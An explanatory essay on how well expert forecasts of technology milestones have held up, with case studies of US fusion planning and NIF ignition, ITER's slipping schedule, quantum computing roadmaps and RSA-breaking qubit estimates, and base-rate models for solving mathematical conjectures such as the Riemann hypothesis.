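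The 1998 date depended on funding and on reasonable results by a review in 1979. With better results the tokamak route would finish in 1995, and with worse ones in 2005. If the physics turned out poor, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no date for that case.

They had reason to allow for this. By 1976, plasma electrons had reached 10 to 20% of the temperature a reactor needs, and the heating beams delivered 0.3 megawatts, when a reactor might need about 100. Theory also predicted that plasma would start to lose energy differently just above the temperatures already reached. ERDA warned that the plan was "not a roadmap to be followed blindly".

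### What Congress paid

Rowberg lists what Congress appropriated each year. Converted to 1978 dollars with his price index, the sums compare with the plan as follows.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $325 million |
| 1984 | $413 million | $648 million | $303 million |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $173 million |
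| 1995 | $600 million | $1,041 million | $168 million |
| 1998 | $683 million | $654 million | $99 million |

From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the cost of Logic III.

Funding briefly seemed likely in 1980, when Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant. Dean (2004), who had chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that President Carter signed the law just as the energy crisis was ending, and that the government never carried it out. He notes that the United States built no major magnetic fusion machine after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor.

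Later dates had the same weakness. *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports official targets of 2025 for a demonstration plant and about 2040 for a commercial one. In 1995, according to AIP, a review panel found these dates reasonable if the necessary funds were available. Congress then cut the next year's fusion budget by about a third, and by 2000 the Department of Energy had no target date.

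### How good is the underfunding defence?

Dean has a strong case. Each of ERDA's dates depended on a level of funding that Congress didn't provide, so it would be unfair to count 1998 as a failed prediction. Actual spending fell below even Logic II, and the planners had warned that a plant might never be built if funding was low enough.

But the forecast hasn't been confirmed either. At these budgets, the lack of a plant is equally likely whether the planners judged the difficulty correctly or were far too optimistic, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

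The parts of the programme that did get money provide better evidence. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor and expected it to reach breakeven. The reactor started in December 1982, more than a year late, and didn't burn deuterium and tritium until 1993. According to Rowberg, the best Q that any of the large tokamaks had reached by 2000 was about 0.6. Dean calls this approximately breakeven, although breakeven requires a Q of 1.

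Dates had also slipped while budgets were growing. In 1974 officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor would not be possible before the late 1990s. They had earlier said the mid-1990s. By 1975, annual funding was about two and a half times its 1970 level in real terms. Before the cuts, Congress's auditors had already told legislators not to look to fusion to solve near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979).

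Some of the trouble came from physics that nobody could have scheduled. In the early 1980s researchers found that plasma lost its energy faster when they heated it harder. ERDA had listed the behaviour of hotter plasmas as an open question, but its planners didn't know how unfavourable the answer would be. In 1982 a German group unexpectedly found a way to run a tokamak that kept the energy in about twice as long. In the 1990s, new theoretical work raised doubts about the design of ITER, a planned international tokamak. More money would not have prevented these surprises, but researchers might have encountered them sooner with more machines.

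Funding depended partly on the forecasts. In the mid-1980s the Department of Energy told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the cost of several more decades was a major reason Congress later turned the programme towards basic science. If so, the programme lost some of its funding because the forecast date had moved back. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, gives more weight to outside events and argues that scientific achievements alone never produced a major, lasting increase in support. Oil prices support Conn's explanation of the 1970s boom, but both explanations fit the decline.

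ERDA estimated that the United States made up about a third of the world's fusion effort. By 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, but they didn't build a power plant either. It isn't clear that any of them spent at the rate the 1976 planners wanted, so their failure is only modest evidence against the defence.

### A laser that got its money

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a clearer test because the government paid the $3.5 billion it cost and the laboratory finished it. It began operating in 2009. Its main purpose is nuclear weapons research, but its best-known goal was ignition, when a fusion reaction releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

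NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, whose walls give off X-rays. The X-rays burn away the outside of a fuel capsule a few millimetres across, and the material flying outwards drives the rest inwards. If the centre gets hot and dense enough, fusion begins there. The alpha particles (helium nuclei) it produces then heat the surrounding fuel until it burns too.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed an early plan that aimed at ignition by 2010. Science News' *Ignition Failed* reports that in 2009 officials confidently promised ignition by 30 September 2012. In simulations, the capsule had shrunk to a fortieth of its diameter and released up to 100 times the energy of the laser pulse.

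The schedule was tight even without surprises. The laser was ready in 2009, but most of the measuring equipment wasn't. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* reports that installing and testing this equipment took about half of the three years. When outside experts reviewed the results in May 2012, the laser had met its specification, but the fuel hadn't. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarises their findings.

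| Quantity | Needed or assumed | Position in mid-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel density, measured through the capsule | 100% of requirement | 85% |
| Pressure at the centre | 100% of requirement | 33–50% |
| Speed of the implosion | 370 km per second | Capsule material spoiled the fuel above 300 |
| Outer layer left when such mixing starts | Under 0.28 milligrams | 0.40 milligrams |
| Ignition threshold factor | 1 | 0.1 |

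The last row combines the energy yield and the density of the fuel in one score. *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) defines a score of 1 as a 50% chance that a shot will yield more than a megajoule.

The best simulations had predicted that these designs would ignite, or at least show strong heating by alpha particles. Researchers had to adjust the simulated X-ray strength by as much as 60% to match the measurements, and by about 20% after they corrected their model of the capsule material. The reviewers called ignition in 2012 "highly unlikely", though several were optimistic about the next few years. Some wondered whether the laser was powerful enough at all.

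The deadline passed without ignition. The NNSA, the government agency that funds NIF, counted five of seven key milestones complete, all but significant alpha heating and ignition. The team had met the goals that required building excellent equipment, which mostly took long, steady work, and missed the ones that depended on an incomplete theory. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012), an NNSA official admits that the schedule had assumed the simulations were a good guide.

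Officials then became much more careful. Physics Today's *US government sets plan for National Ignition Facility* (2012) describes a new three-year deadline, this time for finding out whether NIF's methods could achieve ignition. AIP reported that in May 2016 the NNSA wrote that the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration "and not when it will occur". According to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*, the agency knew of no target design that would guarantee success.

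Researchers kept changing the target. They replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and then made the diamond ones larger, which *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) credits with the biggest improvement. One shot in August 2021 yielded 1.3 megajoules. A year later McCall (2022), in *Cloud and Microjet Mix*, was still proposing reasons why yields had been so low. Ignition came four months after that, on 5 December 2022. *Co4ICF* (2026) gives the figures:

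3.15 megajoules released ÷ 2.05 megajoules of laser light ≈ 1.5

NIF has since repeated the result, and a shot in February 2024 yielded about 5 megajoules.

The campaign had allowed about three and a half years from the laser's completion to ignition, but it took nearly fourteen. A lack of money doesn't explain the original miss, since about 80% of NIF's time in the last two years of the campaign went to ignition experiments. It may explain some of the later delay, because the NNSA then cut ignition's share to less than half. The reviewers who had thought the laser too weak were also wrong, since NIF ignited its fuel with essentially the same laser.

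Researchers also achieved ignition before they could make good predictions. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) reports that researchers still have to reduce the laser power in their simulations by as much as 15–20% to get the timing right. They reached ignition partly by trial and error, which is hard to schedule.

### ITER's moving dates

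Tokamak researchers have been waiting for ITER, under construction in southern France. It should release ten times as much energy as its operators use to heat the plasma, but it won't make electricity. The European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea are building it under an agreement that took effect in 2007.

The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) gives the successive schedules for ITER. The original projection was to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020. In 2016 the partners moved the end of construction to 2025 and full operation to 2035. In July 2024 they moved full operation, with a burning plasma, to 2039. Research is now due to start in 2034. The machine was expected to be ready to run in nine or ten years in 2007, and again in 2016 and 2024.

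ITER's expected cost roughly doubled over the same period, from $10 billion to just over $20 billion. Since ITER hasn't yet made a plasma, plasma physics can't have caused its recent delays. They came mainly from making and assembling huge, unfamiliar parts from several countries, and from repairing faulty ones. This work looks like grind, yet the dates slipped about as badly as NIF's. The plasma physics won't be tested until the machine runs.

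### Plans in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Energy published a new fusion roadmap in October 2025, with tasks for the next 2–3, 3–5 and 5–10 years. The department promises public research facilities to support private companies as they expand in the 2030s. It gives that date only for the facilities and leaves the first commercial plant to the companies. The table below shows progress so far in the roadmap's six technical areas, as listed by the Congressional Research Service.

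| Area | Still needed | Demonstrated so far |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | A burning plasma that lasts | Ignition for under a nanosecond at NIF; a 22-minute plasma, without significant fusion, in a French tokamak in 2025 |
| Structural materials | Years of service under intense neutrons | Tests in fission reactors and accelerators, but not in a fusion plant's conditions |
| Inner walls | The same, with extreme heat | Short runs in research tokamaks |
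| Blanket around the plasma | Capturing heat and making new tritium | Small experiments; no fusion machine has bred its own fuel |
| Tritium processing | Continuous recycling at plant scale | Handling and recycling in research machines |
| Whole plant | Reliable electricity for the grid | Nothing |

ERDA's planners would recognise nearly all of this. The 21 areas of work they listed in 1976 already included materials, blankets, tritium processing and plant maintenance. The list was good and has held up much better than their dates, though most of the engineering on it has yet to be tested in a working fusion plant.

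The new roadmap also depends on money. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reports that one federal agency committed a record $135 million to fusion over 18 months while the administration sought to cut other parts of the fusion budget. The National Academies concluded in 2021 that a pilot plant between 2035 and 2040 would require urgent investment by government and industry.

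Private companies give earlier dates, and they have raised much more money than before, nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025 according to an industry survey. Most of those surveyed expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. Helion Energy has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity in 2028, and in December 2025 it still said it was making progress towards that date. Commonwealth Fusion Systems had hoped to pass breakeven in 2025. It now aims to do so with a tokamak in 2027, and then to build a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia.

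Pacific Fusion plans to crush its fuel with pulses of electric current and, by 2030, to get more energy from the fuel than its whole facility uses. This is a much harder test than NIF's, because a laser wastes most of the electricity it draws. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion*, which sets out the company's approach, puts NIF's gain at only 0.016 by this measure, so breakeven requires a gain about 60 times higher. The paper gives gains of 1.36 and 4.75 for two of the company's designs, but these are calculations for a machine that doesn't exist yet, and NIF's designers had impressive calculations too. Pacific Fusion has an advantage over them because it can check its models against real ignition shots.

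Unlike the 1976 dates, several of these will be easy to check soon, and the companies have already raised much of the money. Commonwealth's date comes first. No tokamak has passed breakeven yet, and even if Commonwealth's does so in 2027, it won't breed tritium or generate electricity. The company would still have to show that it can do both before its plant in Virginia could run as planned.

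## Quantum computing before a design was chosen

By 1976, American fusion planners had chosen the tokamak as their main approach. Quantum computing had no favoured design in 2002, when a panel of physicists and computer scientists began drawing up a roadmap for the US government. At least seven kinds of hardware were competing. The panel thought the design that eventually succeeded might not exist yet, but it still set goals for 2007 and 2012.

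### Physical and logical qubits

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Almost anything with two suitable quantum states can serve as a qubit, such as an atom with two energy levels or a tiny superconducting circuit. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers efficiently. This method would break RSA, an encryption system that is secure only while factoring is impractically slow. The usual benchmark is RSA-2048, which relies on numbers 2,048 bits long.

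Heat and stray radiation easily disturb qubits. The disturbance can cause a bit flip, which swaps 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which reverses the relative phase between them. Even a high-quality qubit operation fails about once in a thousand tries, and breaking an RSA-2048 key takes billions of operations.

The remedy is quantum error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable logical qubit over many unreliable physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for errors without reading the information itself. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to theoretical work in 1995 and 1996. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Above it, the extra qubits introduce more errors than they remove.

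By the late 1990s, physicists had good reason to think that a large quantum computer was possible. Their evidence was a calculation of the kind Drexler calls exploratory engineering, and it did not show when such a computer would be built.

### A roadmap without a machine

ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) is the second version of a document first released in December 2002. ARDA, the Advanced Research and Development Activity, funded research for US intelligence agencies. Its 18 panel members judged every kind of hardware by the criteria of one of their number, the IBM physicist David DiVincenzo. DiVincenzo's criteria list what a quantum computer needs, whatever it is made of:

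1. qubits that behave in well-understood ways and that engineers can add without the cost growing exponentially
2. a way to set all the qubits to a known starting state
3. information that survives much longer than one operation takes
4. a set of operations sufficient for any quantum computation
5. a way to read individual qubits

Two more criteria cover sending quantum information from place to place. The panel gave each approach one of three colours on each criterion to show whether researchers had demonstrated proof of principle for a promising method, had proposed a method without enough proof, or knew of no workable method.

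A separate table recorded what each approach had achieved so far, from making a single qubit to running simple algorithms on three to ten logical qubits. The best feature of the roadmap was that it assessed potential and progress separately. Anyone who looked only at progress would have overrated nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses the nuclei of atoms in a molecule as qubits. NMR had already completed many of the steps, but its liquid form had poor prospects of growing into a large computer.

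The criteria describe functions, so the panel could list steps without choosing a design. The Foresight Institute reports that Drexler cited this roadmap as an example for technologies whose physical form is still uncertain. It is a good model, but quantum computing had an advantage over molecular nanotechnology because quantum computing theorists could already estimate how accurate each operation had to be. The National Research Council found in 2006 that nobody could predict the error rates of molecular assemblers.

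The roadmap also influenced which work received money. When ARDA and the US Army Research Office (ARO) jointly called for research proposals, they told applicants to link their projects' milestones to the roadmap.

ARDA's panel called its objective for 2012 "a desired outcome, not a prediction", though it believed the objective was attainable. It wrote that nobody could expect breakthroughs in basic science to happen on a timetable, and it found advances in theory particularly hard to schedule. In 2004 the panel considered whether a faster schedule was possible. Most of the comments it had received described the goals as ambitious yet attainable, and the panel kept them.

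### Scoring the goals

The table below splits the panel's goals into parts and gives the first good demonstration of each part. Trapped ions are charged atoms that electric fields hold in place, and neutral atoms are uncharged atoms, usually held by lasers.

| Goal | Due | Done | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode a logical qubit in several physical qubits | 2007 | 1998, then 2004 | NMR, then trapped ions |
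| Correct its errors repeatedly | 2007 | 2011 for phase flips, 2021 for both kinds | Trapped ions |
| Make information last longer by correcting it | 2007 | 2016 narrowly, 2023 clearly | Superconducting circuits |
| Transfer a logical qubit to other physical qubits | 2007 | 2021 in a simple form, 2024 with high accuracy | Trapped ions |
| Run a concatenated error-correcting code | 2012 | 2005, on four nuclei | NMR |
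| Approach the limit of what ordinary computers can simulate | 2012 | 2019 | Superconducting circuits |
| Run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits | 2012 | About 2023 | Trapped ions and neutral atoms |

Researchers reached two of the goals early, but this is weak evidence of progress towards a large machine. One goal was to encode a logical qubit, which physicists had already done with NMR before the panel first met. The other was to run a concatenated code, in which each qubit of one error-correcting code is itself a logical qubit made with another. An NMR group ran a small one in 2005, seven years ahead of schedule, but the panel had in mind a machine with about 50 physical qubits. Milestones need careful wording, or somebody will meet them without making the progress they were supposed to measure.

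The demanding goals were met late. Repeated correction of both kinds of error was due five years after the panel first met but took about 19 years. The full 2012 goals took between 17 and 21 years instead of ten. Leading specialists had made the original estimates after carefully listing the steps, and their colleagues mostly found the estimates reasonable.

ARDA's panel also got the order wrong. It expected that any approach that met the 2007 goals would then have the 2012 goals within reach. But in 2019 Google built a 53-qubit chip that pushed the limits of what classical computers could simulate, two years before anyone had repeatedly corrected both kinds of error. Making more qubits turned out to be easier than making them accurate enough for error correction.

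No single kind of hardware reached every goal first, so the panel was right not to choose one. If it had backed only the leading hardware in 2002, it would probably have chosen NMR or trapped ions, which might have delayed the superconducting and neutral-atom machines even further.

### Why the National Academies gave no date

Sixteen years after the first roadmap, another expert committee declined to set dates. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) calls predicting when a particular kind of machine will exist "a task fraught with unknowns". Route Fifty's *A 10-year march toward quantum computing* (2018) reports that the committee declined because too many intermediate achievements were still needed. A codebreaking machine would have to be about 100,000 times larger than the machines of the time, with error rates about 100 times lower. The National Academies also thought it was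 too early to commit to one kind of hardware, although most quantum computers by then used trapped ions or superconducting circuits.

According to Scientific American's *Is the U.S. Lagging in the Quest for Quantum Computing?*, the committee considered a machine that could break the strongest codes highly unlikely within a decade. Its members had also heard from the directors of other large projects, including new supercomputers, memory chips and ITER, who reported similar time frames. Such experience can support a claim that something won't happen before a certain year, since even a project with a finished design takes years to complete, but it can't show when a project without a design will finish.

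The committee offered milestones and metrics instead of a date. According to AIP, the milestones included a calculation that ordinary computers can't perform and a commercially useful machine. The main metric was the number of physical qubits at a given error rate. Once error correction worked, observers could count logical qubits instead.

Such a count could eventually support a date by trend extrapolation:

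years left = log(qubits needed ÷ qubits available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the best machine has 10 good logical qubits, then 20 two years later, and 40 two years after that. If breaking RSA-2048 takes about 1,400, the number must double about five more times, which would take roughly ten years. Three measurements make a weak trend, but each new machine would strengthen or correct the forecast. No such series existed in 2019 because nobody had a logical qubit good enough to count.

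Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google (2026) doubt that counting is the right approach. They argue in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that quantum computing is still in an "era of ferment", in which different designs compete, as steam, electric and petrol cars once did. After one design wins, a simple measure such as miles per gallon tracks progress well. Before that, progress comes in jumps, as engineers bring error rates below the threshold or learn to link separate modules.

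Babbush and colleagues use the example of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. Some researchers have proposed a series of test problems, from 6-bit keys up to the 256-bit keys in real use. If engineers solve all their scaling problems before they build a machine that can break a 32-bit key, a machine for 256-bit keys could follow soon after, and breaking the smaller keys would give almost no warning. Babbush and colleagues also expect laboratories to publish less as they get closer to breaking 256-bit keys. Babbush's team withheld the details of its improved attack and released a cryptographic proof that it has one.

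This is a good objection to extrapolating qubit counts, but not to tracking progress in general. Observers can track the obstacles, as ARDA did in its 2004 table, and revise their forecasts when engineers overcome one. Secrecy is the harder problem, because observers can't track results that nobody publishes.

### Below the threshold

Engineers have since overcome the most important obstacle. In December 2024 Google published results from Willow, a 105-qubit superconducting chip. Google's researchers stored a logical qubit in three different sizes of grid made of physical qubits, and each increase in size cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.1. The largest grid had an error rate of about 0.14% per round of checking. Until then, critics could reasonably wonder whether this kind of error correction would help in practice as the code grew.

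Neutral-atom systems have also passed this test. Cain and colleagues report that these systems have operated at about half the threshold error rate and run fault-tolerant processing on up to 500 qubits. Other researchers have trapped arrays of 6,100 atomic qubits but did not compute with them. Nobody has yet combined these abilities in one machine.

Being just below the threshold is still expensive. One published design for breaking RSA-2048 needs logical qubits that fail only once in 10¹⁵ rounds. If errors kept falling at Willow's rate, engineers would have to enlarge the code about 37 more times, to a grid 81 qubits wide. Each logical qubit would then need

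2 × (81 + 1)² ≈ 13,400 physical qubits

The design assumes more accurate hardware, with one error per thousand operations. At that rate, a grid 25 qubits wide is enough, which takes only 1,352 physical qubits. Improving the accuracy of the qubits would therefore reduce the number needed by about nine tenths, and a count of qubits alone would not reflect this progress.

### The requirement falls

That design comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had estimated that factoring a number of that size would take 20 million physical qubits. Both papers make the same assumptions about the hardware, so the twentyfold drop to under a million comes entirely from better theory.

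Part of it came from an idea that few people expected. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring a number of a given length requires at least that many logical qubits, because the computer has to hold numbers that long while it does arithmetic. In 2024 three French-based cryptographers, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, found a way to work with much smaller intermediate values. Their method needed about a thousand times as many basic operations as the 2019 design, which made it look impractical. Gidney reduced the number of operations more than a hundredfold and combined the method with denser storage for idle qubits. His total has three parts:

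| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense storage for idle qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Ordinary storage for active qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

He rounded this up to a million to leave some slack. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the French method was an insight, and much of the rest was grind that became worthwhile only because of it.

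Estimates published in 2026 are lower still, but they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses more efficient codes that need connections between distant qubits. Cain and colleagues get such connections by moving atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) uses superconducting qubits designed to have almost no bit flips, so most of the error correction can be used for phase flips.

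| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time per key | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Distant connections |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 11,000–14,000 | Years | The same, with less done in parallel |
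| Londe, 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

The lowest estimates need the most caution. Babbush and colleagues object that the Pinnacle design links each qubit to ten others, which is harder to build than a flat grid, and that nobody has thoroughly simulated its codes. They think a larger but simpler machine may be easier to make. Google builds simple grids, so it isn't a neutral judge, but several of the low estimates come from companies with their own designs to promote. Londe's figure assumes that a bit flip happens about once a century. If one happened every hour, the requirement would rise to about 45,000 qubits. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes every qubit on the grid works.

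The decline is clear over a longer period. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the requirement at about a billion qubits in 2010 and a million in 2025, so it halved about every 18 months on average.

### What a moving target does to a date

Babbush and colleagues compare the situation to a race in which hardware engineers run towards the finish line while theorists move the line closer. Google's own chips show how much each group has contributed:

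2019: 20,000,000 qubits needed ÷ 53 available ≈ 380,000

2025: 1,000,000 qubits needed ÷ 105 available ≈ 9,500

The gap shrank by a factor of 40. Theorists' work narrowed it by a factor of 20, and the larger chip by only a factor of two. These figures don't count the hardware engineers' work in making the qubits accurate enough for error correction. Still, someone tracking only chip size would have missed most of the change.

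To see how this affects a forecast, suppose that the best machine has 1,000 sufficiently accurate qubits, that the number doubles every two years, and that breaking RSA-2048 takes a million such qubits.

| What happens to the requirement | Years until a machine meets it |
|---|---|
| It stays at 1 million | 20 |
| It falls to 100,000 at once and stays there | 13 |
| It halves every two years | 10 |

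In the second case, one theoretical paper brings the date forward by almost seven years on the day it appears. Tracking hardware would not have predicted that. Assuming that the requirement will keep halving would also be a mistake. Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut his estimate by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. An algorithm that uses about 1,400 logical qubits also needs at least that many physical ones.

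The date also depends on the target. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break one in minutes. Quantum computers may therefore break elliptic-curve cryptography, which is widely used, before they can break RSA-2048.

### Company roadmaps

The most specific dates now come from company roadmaps. The Quantum Insider's *NERSC Study Sees Quantum Computing Nearing Practical Use For U.S. Science* describes a review of these roadmaps by a US government supercomputing centre. Some companies claimed that performance would improve by up to nine orders of magnitude in a decade, or about eightfold every year, compared with a factor of 32 in a decade under Moore's law.

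Their record on machines that were due by the end of 2025 is mixed.

| Company | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | All on time |
| IBM | A system with over 4,000 qubits | 2025 | Not built on schedule |
| Quantinuum | A trapped-ion machine with 96 qubits | 2025 | On time, with 98 |
| PsiQuantum | About a million qubits made from light | Mid-2020s | Company moved the date to 2027 or later |

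The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing Roadmaps* (2025) still listed IBM's 4,000-qubit target in May 2025, but IBM had already turned to smaller and more accurate chips. The main processor it announced that November had 120 qubits. The change was probably sensible. IBM had delivered its 1,121-qubit chip on schedule, yet Google demonstrated error correction below the threshold on a chip with a tenth as many qubits. IBM's early roadmap set targets for the number of qubits, which engineers can meet without getting much closer to a useful computer.

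The targets in the newer roadmaps are in logical qubits, which are a better measure of progress but make the targets harder to meet. IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029, about a seventh of what Gidney's design needs. Quantinuum plans a fully fault-tolerant machine for the same year. IonQ, which uses trapped ions as Quantinuum does, is aiming for two million physical qubits by 2030. The companies know which problems they have to solve to meet these dates, but they have never built machines of this kind, so their success with earlier chips is only weak evidence that they will be on time.

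Governments and companies that depend on RSA can't wait for a reliable estimate of when a quantum computer could break it, because replacing encryption takes years and an eavesdropper can store messages today and decrypt them later. The US standards agency NIST has proposed deprecating vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he agrees with those deadlines because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

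## Unsolved mathematical problems

The number of qubits needed to break RSA fell partly because three cryptographers had an idea that few people expected. In pure mathematics, solving a problem can depend almost entirely on such ideas. A famous open problem has an exact goal, because mathematicians can check whether a proof settles it, but usually nobody can list the steps to a proof in advance.

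For a long time the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous example. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out fairly regularly. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, so it is easy to estimate how many primes are below N. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found a formula for the error in such estimates, which adds up waves, one for each point where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros lie on one line, which would make the error about as small as possible.

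Armstrong and Sotala used this problem in 2012 as an example of one that needs an insight. They said only that its age suggested it wasn't about to be solved, and that any prediction would need much wider error bars than one about routine work.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Several independently written programs had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement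 of the hypothesis.

The proof came 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala wrote. Even with no idea of the steps, a forecaster in 2012 could have given a probability that it would come within 14 years.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

The simplest model is again a constant hazard rate h, which stays the same however long the problem has been open. It is easier to picture as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance that the problem is still open to fall to one half:

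half-life ≈ ln 2 ÷ h

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) estimates the half-life from history. In 2014 the researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when each was proposed and, if it had been settled, when. They updated the list in 2020. Averaging the settled ones alone would make the wait look too short, because many of the slowest were still open. They therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each open conjecture as having survived up to its present age. The resulting curve closely fits a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years:

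h = 0.693 ÷ 117 ≈ 0.6% a year

chance of a solution within 14 years = 1 − 2^(−14/117) ≈ 8%

Bergal, the study's corresponding author, warns that Wikipedia lists conjectures people remember. The true half-life is longer than estimated if people remember old conjectures mainly when somebody has solved them, but the half-life for ordinary conjectures is shorter if people remember the especially hard ones. The curve also has few data points for the longest waits.

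### The rule of succession

The second method uses only the history of the problem itself. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a repeated trial with an unknown chance of success. His rule of succession starts from the assumption that every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. Each failure then makes the high values less believable. If each year counts as a trial and n years have passed without a solution:

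chance of a solution within the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

In 2012 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 153 years, so the chance of a solution within the next 14 was 14 ÷ 168, or about 8%. Counting in months instead of years hardly changes the result.

Laplace's rule quantifies Armstrong and Sotala's remark about age. In 1873, when the hypothesis was 14 years old, the same formula would have given a probability of 14 ÷ 29, or 48%, for the following 14 years. AI Impacts' model gives 8% for a 14-year period regardless of the hypothesis's age. The two methods agree for 2012 only because the hypothesis's age was then close to 169 years, the average wait implied by AI Impacts' half-life.

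The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because other reasonable choices give very different answers.

| Method | Chance, in 2012, of a solution by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rule of succession, counting from 1859 | 14 ÷ 168 ≈ 8% |
| The same, with a prior that favours extreme rates (Jeffreys) | 4% |
| Counting from 1900, when David Hilbert put it on his list of problems | 14 ÷ 127 ≈ 11% |
| Counting from 2000, when it became a Millennium Prize Problem | 14 ÷ 27 ≈ 52% |
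| Counting effort instead of years | 14 ÷ 65 ≈ 22% |
| AI Impacts' half-life | 8% |

The last starting date in the table is more reasonable than its result suggests. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, chosen because they were still open. Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, a 2021 essay on a forecasting website, argues that the years before 2000 are therefore weak evidence, since a problem solved in 1950 could not have made the list. But 12 years of one problem is too little data, so the essay pools all seven. One solution in 147 problem-years gives a rate of 2 ÷ 149, or 1.3% a year for each problem.

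The effort row also follows the essay. If work on the Riemann hypothesis grew by 2% a year, all the work since 1859 equals only about 50 years of work at the latest pace. This seems better than counting calendar years, but nobody has measured the effort, and it may have been small even recently. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* is about this hypothesis.

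Under both methods, a forecaster should have been very uncertain about the remaining wait. Laplace's rule, counted from 1859, gives a 90% range of 8 to 2,900 years, and AI Impacts' half-life gives about 9 to 500 years. The actual wait of 14 years falls inside both ranges, but they are too wide to have been much use for government planning.

### What happened to the base rate in 2026

Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so the Riemann proof alone doesn't discredit these methods. Everything else that AI solved in the same few months is stronger evidence against them.

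In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model. Many mathematicians were calling the change in AI's ability a phase transition, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems.

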